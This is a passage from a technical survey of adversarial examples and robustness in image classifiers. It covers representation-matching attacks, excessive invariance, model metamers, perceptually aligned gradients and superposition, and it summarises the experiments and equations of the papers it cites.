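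The copied representations also resembled those of real images near the guide in two statistical tests, whereas representations produced by attacks on the label did not. Attacks on the label also preserved more of the source's representation. At FC7, the source and the altered image shared 39% of their active units after an attack on the label, but only 12% after an attack on the representation.

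Sabour and colleagues then used an image prior to invert the altered images' representations. The reconstructions from FC7 looked like the guide. Someone who saw only the reconstruction would conclude that the network had received the guide image, even though the input looked like the source to any person.

The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes became visible. When an image was altered to fool one network, another network misclassified it 54% of the time on average, but usually not as the guide's class, so the match was largely specific to the network under attack.

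### Is training to blame?

The columns for random weights show that an untrained network's representations are about as easy to manipulate as a trained network's, even though the untrained network has learned no patterns. The attack therefore can't show, on its own, that training taught the network to rely on patterns people cannot see. Sabour and colleagues suspected that the structure of deep networks was a significant factor.

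A linear example shows how an untrained network could have this weakness. Suppose R is a random linear map from 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 units, the sizes in ResNet-50. To give x₁ the representation of x₂, a change only has to agree with x₂ − x₁ along the 2,048 directions that the map reads, and it can be zero along all the others. The shortest such change typically has a length of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2048}{150528}} \approx 0.117$$

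times the length of x₂ − x₁. If the two photographs differ by about 0.3 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of about 0.035 per value, or 9 levels out of 255, makes the representations identical. The change would look like noise because the directions are random.

Real networks aren't linear, so this is only an illustration. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with a linear approximation around the source image, the resulting images covered no more than about 20% of the distance to the guide. The non-linear parts of the network evidently make the attack much more effective, and nobody has fully explained how.

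*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) defends standard representations by pointing out that such attacks need noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A unit could therefore track dogs reliably in real photographs and still respond to a doctored picture of a car. On this reading, the manipulation is compatible with the evidence that units or directions match human concepts, because that evidence comes from ordinary images. But the manipulation does rule out the stronger claim that a high activation guarantees the concept is visible.

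### Standard and robust networks compared

Engstrom and colleagues asked whether adversarial training removes the weakness. They started from an image x₁ and looked for the change that brings its representation closest to that of another image x₂:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

This is representation inversion without an image prior. The basic version put effectively no limit on the size of δ, so the search could turn x₁ into x₂.

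In a standard ResNet-50, the result still looked like x₁, even though its representation nearly matched that of x₂. In a robust ResNet-50, the result came to resemble x₂, showing the same kind of object or scene but not every detail, whether the search began with a photograph or noise. This held even when x₂ came from a class absent from the training images or was an artificial pattern. The robust representation therefore preserves visual information beyond what it needs to tell the training classes apart.

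Adversarial training might have protected the network only very close to each image. The robust network was trained on perturbations of length up to 3. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, a perturbation of that length changes each one by less than 0.008, or about 2 levels out of 255. If the protection ended there, the search could move slightly further away and match x₂ with invisible patterns, as it does in a standard network.

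To check, Engstrom and colleagues limited the length of δ and recorded the best match within each limit:

$$y(r) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le r} \frac{\lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2}{\lVert R(x_2)\rVert_2}$$

For the standard network, y(r) fell close to 0, a perfect match, while the image was still near x₁. For the robust network, it stayed high until r was far above the 3 used in training. Even when r was too small for a good match, the altered image began to show visible traces of x₂. A close match in the robust network's representation therefore seems to require a visible resemblance.

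Engstrom and colleagues found the same contrast when they maximised single components of R(x) by plain gradient ascent. Doing this in a standard network gives mostly meaningless images. In the robust network, maximising a given component produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, including noise, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most. They could also add stripes to a photograph by raising one component until it exceeded all the others.

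These experiments provide evidence about what R(x) encodes. In the robust network, the easiest way to raise a component of R(x) is to add something a person can see. In the standard network, visible content also influences R(x), since the network classifies photographs well, but so do patterns with no visible content, and gradient descent finds those patterns first. Engstrom and colleagues supported their comparison with example pictures rather than tests with people, but two later groups ran such tests.

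### Visible changes that the network ignores

The manipulations so far exploit a representation's excessive sensitivity to changes that people can't see. A network can also fail to respond when the content of an image changes completely. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

Most networks discard information layer by layer, which makes it hard to work out exactly what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that keeps everything until its last step. It converts the d values of an image into d other numbers through a function F that also runs backwards. The first numbers, $z_s$, are the class scores, and the classifier makes no use of the rest, $z_n$. Combining the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another gives a new image:

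$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big)$$

The new image has exactly the same class scores as x₁, so the network gives it the same probability for every class, but on ImageNet it looked like x₂. A picture of almost any object could be given any set of 1,000 scores in this way. The classifier was roughly as accurate as common networks of its time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

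Some invariance is unavoidable. The network reduces an image's 150,528 values to 1,000 scores, so many images must share the same scores. Ideally those images would differ only in ways that don't matter for the label, such as the position of a dog, but here they showed different kinds of object.

Jacobsen and colleagues repeated the test on an ordinary ResNet-152, using gradient descent to match the scores as Sabour and colleagues had done for representations, and found the same failure. Both tests matched the class scores, which are computed after R(x), so they show what doesn't affect the final output. In the invertible network, no two images share the full set of d numbers, so those numbers still contain the information missing from the class scores, but the classifier doesn't use it.

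They attribute the problem to the usual loss function, which gives a network no incentive to use everything that distinguishes the classes once a few features predict the label well on the training images. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ and train the main network to make that prediction fail. This explicit regularisation pushes the useful information into $z_s$.

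Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but leave the prediction the same. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction the same under any change within a size limit. If some change within that limit turns one class into another in people's eyes, the network learns to ignore a difference that should change its prediction.

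### Can people recognise what the network treats as the same?

In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to neural networks. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network.

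They started from noise and, without an image prior, changed the pixels over 24,000 steps to match all of the photograph's activations at the chosen stage. They kept a metamer only if its activations were much closer to the photograph's than the activations of random pairs of images were to each other, and if the network assigned it to the same category as the photograph. People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "keyboard". Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, and people recognised roughly 89% of unaltered photographs.

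In ten networks trained to recognise objects, five of them on especially large datasets, metamers from the early stages were easy to recognise and looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell stage by stage and was near chance at the end, though the networks themselves still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. The results for other kinds of training were as follows:

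| Training | Human recognition of metamers from late stages |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Near chance |
| Self-supervised, without labels | Close to chance at the final stages |
| Photographs with altered textures, to encourage the use of shape | No better than standard training |
| Random perturbations | Clearly worse than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Significantly better than standard training, but well below photographs |

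The texture result suggests that a preference for texture does not explain the unrecognisable metamers. This is relevant to the view that networks rely on patterns people cannot see.

Metamers from robust networks were more recognisable in every case, which supports what Engstrom and colleagues had concluded from pictures. But a network's degree of robustness did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because robust networks as a group differed from the others. Among 25 robust networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, including against attacks like those of Sabour and colleagues, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. That version differed from ordinary AlexNet by filtering out fine detail before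 shrinking its feature maps.

Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, and people were best at recognising metamers from the networks whose metamers other networks also recognised best. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the invisible patterns are useful ones that many networks share. A metamer contains whatever produces the usual response in its own network, so a second network that relied on the same patterns should often get the category right. Much of what produces that response in a standard network instead seems specific to that network, as in the attack Nakkiran designed to avoid useful patterns. The other networks may also have failed simply because the metamers were so unlike any photograph.

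### Does the verdict depend on the regulariser?

Other researchers had used the same general method and judged standard networks much more favourably. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the layers of a standard network using an image prior that favours smooth images. They found that all the convolutional layers gave photographically faithful reconstructions, though these became fuzzier with depth.

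Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that such choices are the main reason for the conflicting verdicts. They write the quantity to minimise as

$$\frac{\lVert R(x_t) - R(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert R(x_t)\rVert_2} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

where $x_t$ is the target image and $\mathcal{R}$ is a regulariser on the image, not on the network. They compared three choices:

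- No regulariser, so $\mathcal{R}$ is zero.
- An image prior, combining several of the usual constraints.
- An adversarial regulariser, which rewards pictures for looking different from the target.

The program LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look. It is based on the early layers of a vision network and was adjusted to match people's judgements. A network's score is the share of reconstructions that LPIPS rates as closer to the target than to the random image where the search began.

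| Network | No regulariser | Image prior | Adversarial regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, standard | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, robust | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, robust | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, robust | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

With an image prior, the robust VGG-16 looks about half as human-like as the robust ResNet-18, and without a regulariser it looks as bad as a standard network. The two robust networks had similar accuracy with and without an attack, so adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee a representation that people would recognise.

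Nanda and colleagues recommend using no regulariser when comparing networks. As in feature visualisation, an image prior can lead researchers to credit the network with structure that the prior supplied. It also fails on targets with a lot of fine detail, because it removes that detail. The adversarial regulariser, by contrast, makes nearly every network look bad, so it can't show which training methods help.

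Their tests with people support the basic contrast. Without a regulariser, people judged 99.5% of the robust ResNet-50's reconstructions to be closer to the target than to the starting image, against 5.3% for the standard network. The corresponding LPIPS figures were 53.6% and 0.4%, so the percentages in the table probably understate how good the robust reconstructions look, though the networks ranked similarly on both measures.

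The adversarial scores need more caution because the search was designed to maximise LPIPS distance from the target, and the same measure was then used to score the results. Since LPIPS is built on a vision network, it may have rated some images as far from their targets even though a person would find them similar. Nanda and colleagues show examples from a robust network that look nothing like their targets, but they did not test this regulariser with people.

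Leaving out the regulariser doesn't remove all bias. Gradient descent finds some solutions far more easily than others, and aspects of the network's architecture, such as overlapping filters, can leave noise in the image. Nanda and colleagues found that the starting image made little difference, but they used gradient descent throughout. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample evenly from all matching images. An inversion without a regulariser therefore shows that unrecognisable matches exist and are easy to reach, but not what share of all possible matches they make up.

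Even so, the main result does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness constraints when making metamers from a standard AlexNet. This made the metamers more recognisable, but still less recognisable than metamers made from a robust AlexNet without the constraints. In the table above, robust networks also did better than standard ones of the same design, both with an image prior and with no regulariser.

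### What adversarial training costs, and where it stands now

Even if robust networks have more legible representations, their lower accuracy on ordinary images is the main obstacle to using them everywhere. The ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained adversarially on ImageNet classified 57.9% of unaltered images correctly, against 76.1% for the standard version. Under perturbations of length 3, the robust network classified 35.2% correctly and the standard one 0.1%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad groups of animals, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images was smaller, from 98.0% for the standard network to 92.4% for the robust one.

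Newer robust networks are much more accurate, but they still do worse on unaltered images than comparable standard networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust networks with standard ones that have the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the robust networks scored between 50% and 84% on unaltered images, and between 26% and 64% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. One of the strongest, based on the large vision transformer Swin-L, scored 78.8% and 62.1%. It therefore beats the standard ResNet-50 of 2019 on unaltered images, but an attack still changes its answer from right to wrong on about 17% of them. Much of its accuracy comes from a larger and more modern design, and *VanillaBench* finds that adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered images when the architecture is held constant.

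Adversarial training also takes more computation, because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Engstrom and colleagues used seven attack steps per weight update, which makes training take roughly eight times as much computation. The robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include transformers and modern convolutional networks trained with three attack steps, which takes roughly four times the normal computation, for up to 300 passes through the data. As its title indicates, that study does not treat robustness as a guarantee of human-like categories, which fits the weak correlation that Feather and colleagues found among robust networks.

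Most vision encoders in use have had no adversarial training, and recent evidence suggests they remain easy to manipulate. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied two systems, SuperVLAD and BoQ, that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a collection. Under attack, the top match from both unmodified systems showed the wrong place for every photograph.

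This is only indirect evidence about general-purpose encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. An attack only has to push the correct place out of first position to lower the score, which is easier than matching a chosen image's representation. But the attack still has to change the representation, because these systems compare images by their representations rather than by labels.

The same study measured how much ordinary performance the systems lose when adversarial training begins after normal training. With plain adversarial training, SuperVLAD lost 9.5 percentage points and BoQ lost 6.9 within three passes through the data. With a gentler method introduced in the study, SuperVLAD scored 47.3% under attack and lost 4.6 points of ordinary performance, while BoQ scored 55.3% and lost 4.7. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56.1% under attack for SuperVLAD and 58.3% for BoQ, but by the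 time it overtook the gentler method, SuperVLAD had lost 14.3 points of ordinary performance and BoQ had lost 13.0.

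## Why resistance to attack and legible gradients go together

In a standard network, the input gradient (the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel) usually looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that a person can make out the object in the input gradients of adversarially trained networks. This was surprising because adversarial training has no objective that favours legible gradients.

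Researchers call this effect "perceptually aligned gradients", but Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the phrase has different meanings. It can mean that the gradient highlights the relevant parts of a photograph. It can also mean that repeatedly following a class's gradient turns an image into a picture of that class, which is how researchers visualise robust networks without an image prior. Most evidence for either effect comes from example pictures or automatic scores rather than tests with people.

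Robustness might make gradients legible, legible gradients might make a network robust, or some other effect of training might produce both.

### The geometry of a linear classifier

In the simplest classifier, robustness and a kind of legibility are the same quantity, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Suppose the classifier multiplies the image x by weights w, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. The gradient is then w itself, and the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label is

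$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, w\rangle|}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert \cdot |\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between the image and the weights.

The two-pixel image x = (3, 4) has length 5. If the weights point along x, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 5, so an attacker has to erase the whole image to reach the boundary. If the weights are (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the distance is 3, because reducing the first pixel to zero is enough. The most robust weights for this image are therefore a copy of the image.

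Etmann and colleagues call the quantity |⟨x, ∇⟩| / ‖∇‖ the *alignment* of an image x with its gradient ∇. The equality with distance no longer holds when the classifier adds an offset b to the score, and the distance can be as large as the alignment plus |b| / ‖w‖. With weights (1, 0) and an offset of 7, the image (3, 4) is 10 away from the boundary, but its alignment is still 3.

Deep networks have many offsets and many classes. Let g be the gradient of the predicted class's score, g† the gradient of its lead over the nearest rival class, and β† the part of that lead that comes from offsets. For networks built from ReLU units, Etmann and colleagues prove that

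$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \lVert x\rVert \cdot \left\lVert \frac{g^\dagger}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert} - \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rVert + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}$$

Here α(x) is the alignment, and ρ̃(x) estimates the distance by treating the network as linear around x. The middle term appears because an ordinary gradient map shows what raises one class's score, whereas the label depends on the difference between two scores. If the last two terms are small, a large distance means the gradient must resemble the image, but if they are large, a network can be robust without its gradients resembling its images.

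Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on handwritten digits and on ImageNet. More robust networks had higher median alignment on both, although the trend levelled off for digits. Within a single network, images further from the boundary also had higher alignment on digits, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. For the ImageNet network, the median of ⟨x, ∇⟩ / ‖∇‖ was close to zero, so the gradient was about as likely to resemble a photographic negative as the photograph. The geometric argument therefore describes an average trend on ImageNet but is of little use for predicting the alignment of any one photograph. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the network being far from linear.

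They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In a picture of a digit, the black background adds nothing to ⟨x, ∇⟩, even where the gradient marks a missing stroke that would turn a 3 into an 8. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the alignment without changing what the picture shows.

### Robust networks without adversarial training

If legible gradients were a quirk of adversarial training, other ways of making networks robust would not produce them. A gradient penalty is one alternative:

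$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

A small change to the image can raise the loss by at most about the length of the gradient times the length of the change, so a shorter gradient gives more robustness. The penalty does not depend on the gradient's direction, so there is no obvious reason why it should make the gradient easier to read.

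Ross and Doshi-Velez nevertheless found in 2017 that their penalised networks resisted several attacks and had gradient maps that looked more interpretable, according to *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020). One of those attacks takes only a single step, which makes it weaker than projected gradient descent. Etmann and colleagues used the same kind of penalty and confirmed the gain in robustness with stronger, iterative attacks.

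Randomised smoothing is a different method again. It averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If p₁ and p₂ are the averaged probabilities of the two likeliest classes, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

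can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, this radius is 0.73. Adversarial training offers no such proof for large networks, though in practice researchers have to estimate the averages by sampling.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied randomised smoothing to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added random noise but without adversarial examples. They then altered images over 300 gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class, allowing changes of length up to 40. The images acquired recognisable features of that class, whereas the same procedure on a standard network produced grainy versions of the originals. With noise of σ = 0.25 the features were scattered over the image, and with σ = 1 they tended to form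 a single object. Training the underlying network adversarially made little visible difference.

These results show that legible gradients don't require adversarial training. But the evidence is a set of pictures, and the smoothed network differs from the standard one in both its noisy training images and the averaging of its output. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) shows mathematically that training on noisy images contains a hidden objective that aligns the gradients with the data, which suggests that noise can affect gradients directly. If so, noise may produce both the legible gradients and the robustness, without one causing the other.

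Labels don't seem to be essential either. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) trains a representation to preserve information about its input under attack. On CIFAR-10, this representation's gradient maps looked less noisy than those of a similar one without this protection.

### Training for legible gradients

To test the opposite direction, researchers need to make the gradients legible first and then measure robustness. Noack and colleagues did this by giving each training image a target map I(x) and minimising

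$$\ell \;-\; \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla f_c(x),\, I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m \lVert \nabla f_c(x)\rVert$$

where f_c is the score of the correct class. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the third keeps the gradient short. They made the targets by averaging an adversarially trained network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and removing the weakest values.

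Shortening the gradient improves robustness by itself, so the controls matter more than the main result. Noack and colleagues randomly rearranged the pixels of each target in one control and took the targets from a standard network in another. They also trained a network with a plain penalty on the gradients of all the class scores. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step attacks.

| Training | No attack | Perturbations of length 0.31 | Up to 4/255 per value | Up to 8/255 per value |
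|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty only | 85.4% | 59.0% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Scrambled targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 58.2% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Intact targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Scrambled targets alone raised accuracy from 0.7% to 29.2% under the 4/255 attack, so shorter gradients probably account for more than half of the total gain. But the pattern in the target matters too. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, robustness fell as Noack and colleagues scrambled more of the pixels, even though the gradients became shorter.

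The intact targets came from a robust network, so the new network may have copied that network's robustness through the maps. Noack and colleagues think copying is not the full explanation, because the smoothed maps usually worked better than the robust network's raw gradients. This evidence is suggestive at best, since both kinds of map came from the same robust network.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this problem by using neither perturbed images nor robust networks. They trained the gradient of every class score to point in a chosen direction, without penalising its length. In the crudest version, they picked one training image to represent each class and used the difference between that image and x as the target. The most elaborate version took its targets from a diffusion model. If xₜ is a noisy version of the image, Bayes'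 rule gives

$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t\mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

The two terms on the right are the directions in which the diffusion model would change the image with and without the class as an input. Their difference is the direction that makes the image look more like class y in particular.

Ganz and colleagues first checked that following the trained gradients produced visible features of the target class. They then tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on STL, a set with only 5,000 training images.

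| Data and network | Training | No attack | Perturbations of length 0.5 | Limit per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | One image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| | Diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| | Adversarial (length 0.5) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| | Adversarial (8/255 per value) | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
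| | Diffusion targets | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| | Adversarial (length 0.5) | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Diffusion targets | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| | Adversarial (length 0.5) | 55.0% | 46.0% | 23.3% |

This is the best evidence that shaping a network's gradients can make it robust. Stronger alignment training made the changes to images clearer and the network more robust. The wins over adversarial training are less impressive than they look, because they come from settings where it is known to struggle, such as small data sets and transformers trained from scratch. The diffusion model also supplies information about images that the adversarially trained networks lacked.

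It is less clear that the gradients help because people can understand them. A single arbitrary picture per class is a poor description of what makes something a frog, yet it gave most of the robustness to perturbations of length 0.5. Any target that varies smoothly from image to image might have a similar effect. Scrambling the pixels of these targets, as Noack and colleagues did with theirs, would help settle whether legibility matters.

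*DeepDefense* (2025) offers a partial explanation for why direction matters. The method trains a network so that the gradient at each layer lines up with that layer's input. If the gradient is parallel to the input, a small perturbation perpendicular to the input leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. For the image (3, 4) and weights (3, 4), adding (−0.4, 0.3) to the image changes the score by −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. But an attacker can also make the image fainter, which changes it along its own direction, and the argument doesn't cover that case.

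### Stable explanations

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained networks for stable explanations instead of legible ones. They used class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class score. The values in a map add up to the score, apart from a constant factor. If the true class leads another class by 4 points, an attack has to change the two scores by at least 4 points in total to reverse their order. The two maps must therefore also change by at least 4 in total, or an average of 2 each. A network whose maps can't change that much is safe from the attack.

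The training searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most and penalises that change. On CIFAR-10, under a 200-step attack with a limit of 8/255, the resulting network classified 27.0% of images correctly, compared with 17.0% after adversarial training and 6.0% after standard training. With half that limit, training for stable maps and adversarial training both gave 48.5%. Visualisations of one unit in the new network also resembled those from adversarially trained networks.

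However, 17.0% is a poor result for adversarial training, which reached 37.6% in the study by Ganz and colleagues with a different network and attack but the same limit. A more basic problem is that the maps add up to the scores, so they can't stay stable unless the scores do. Searching for the worst change to the maps is therefore nearly the same as adversarial training, and the experiment is weak evidence on whether legibility causes robustness.

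### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas and colleagues propose a common cause. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as making an ear slightly longer, produce another natural image, but most produce an image that no camera would. Changes of this second kind are "off-manifold", where the manifold is the set of natural images.

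Suppose images have only two pixels, and the two are equal in every natural image. A classifier with weights (1.5, 1.5) gives the image (t, t) a score of 3t. A classifier with weights (11.5, −8.5) gives the same score, because the extra (10, −10) cancels when the pixels are equal, so standard training doesn't favour either one. But an attacker who can make the pixels unequal can move the second classifier's score almost seven times as far with a change of the same length. The second classifier's gradient is also less legible, because it lies mostly along a direction in which no natural image varies.

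In general, the gradient has an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part at right angles to each other, so the penalty on its length splits in two:

$$\lambda\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lambda\,\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}} f\rVert^2$$

The network needs the on-manifold part of the gradient to tell the classes apart, but it can shrink the off-manifold part without losing accuracy on natural images. A penalty that treats every direction alike therefore mainly removes the off-manifold noise. This would explain why gradient penalties make gradients more legible without specifying their direction. It might also explain why Ganz and colleagues obtained robustness by training gradients to align with differences between natural images.

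Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, a model's gradient is mostly on-manifold if and only if the model is relatively insensitive to off-manifold changes. This equivalence is geometric and doesn't show that robust training produces either property. They also argue that being on-manifold isn't enough to make a gradient legible. A natural-looking change to the lawn behind a dog is on-manifold too, but it shouldn't affect the label. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient would exclude such irrelevant parts of the image.

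To test the account, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, each at many strengths. A separate network estimated which changes were on-manifold. They scored a gradient's legibility by using LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity, to compare it with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image.

With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell. On-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same, and the gradients became more legible. Beyond a certain point, the networks also stopped responding to on-manifold changes, and both their accuracy and the legibility of their gradients declined.

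The decline makes sense if legibility depends on which changes the network ignores, but it is hard to explain if robustness itself makes gradients legible. The first explanation may also help to explain why Feather and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness and recognisable metamers among networks that were already robust.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity first. The diffusion model describes whole images, including backgrounds, so a gradient's similarity to it can't show that the gradient ignores irrelevant parts. They tested this separately by adding a letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. Even a standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably.

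### How far the link extends in newer work

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also finds the link in its study of attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct private training images. More robust networks generally had more recognisable structure in their gradients, which would make the gradients easier to exploit. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) assumes the link and uses robust networks to measure how natural a change to an image is.

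*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is less encouraging. It examines the whole region of inputs that a network accepts as examples of a class and compares the main directions of variation in that region with those of natural images. The match was no better than chance for standard networks and improved with robustness, but only to slightly above chance in the most robust networks.

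This result is consistent with the earlier ones, which mostly concern gradients at or near natural photographs. A network can respond sensibly to small changes in a photograph and still accept a vast number of unnatural images. But the result suggests that robust training has brought networks only a little closer to human perception overall.

### Does a legible gradient explain the decision?

A gradient can look like the object without revealing how the network reached its answer. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

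The softmax function depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same quantity h(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of h to each score's gradient. Someone could therefore choose h to make every class's gradient map show a dog, whatever the network responds to.

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, robust networks resist such manipulation because adversarial training uses their gradients. This can be only partly right, because adding h(x) to every score also leaves the loss under attack unchanged, so adversarial training doesn't penalise it. The gradients of the loss and of differences between scores are unaffected, because h cancels out of both. Anyone using a gradient as an explanation should therefore prefer these to the gradient of a single class score.

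Even an accurate gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Etmann and colleagues show that a class score in a ReLU network is exactly ⟨x, ∇⟩, the sum of each pixel value times its gradient, plus a contribution from the offsets. If the score is 10 and ⟨x, ∇⟩ is 4, the gradient accounts for less than half of the score. It seems to account for more in robust networks. In the ImageNet experiments, as robustness increased, the typical size of the gradient's contribution to the predicted class's lead rose from about 40% of the typical lead to almost 100%.

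There is also some evidence that robust networks' gradients highlight the right parts of an image. Srinivas and colleagues cite experiments by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli in which these gradients picked out the regions that determined the class and ignored distracting ones. But legible gradients don't guarantee legible units. When people had photographs to learn from, they understood a robust ResNet-50's units about as well as a standard one's.

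## Whether overlap between features causes adversarial vulnerability

In ordinary photographs, the interference from superposition stays small because few features are active at once and their false signals partly cancel. An attacker can choose a combination of features whose false signals add up. If adversarial perturbations work this way, superposition would explain both why single units are hard to interpret and why tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. It might also explain why adversarial training makes networks seem easier to interpret.

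### Exciting one feature through many others

Elhage and colleagues suggested this link in 2022, using their toy model. Before the offset and the ReLU, the model's estimates of the features are WᵀWx, so row i of WᵀW gives the effect of each feature on the estimate of feature i. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the row is (1, 0, 0, …), and only the feature itself affects its estimate. If they overlap, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can raise each feature with a positive entry and lower each with a negative one, in proportion to the entry's size. All the contributions then have the same sign, and a change of length 1 moves the estimate by the length of the row.

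Suppose 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, so that WWᵀ is 5 times the identity matrix. The squared length of any row is then

$$\lVert (W^\top W)_i \rVert^2 = W_i^\top (W W^\top)\, W_i = 5$$

The most effective change of length 1 therefore moves the target by √5, or about 2.24, compared with 1 when the directions are perpendicular.

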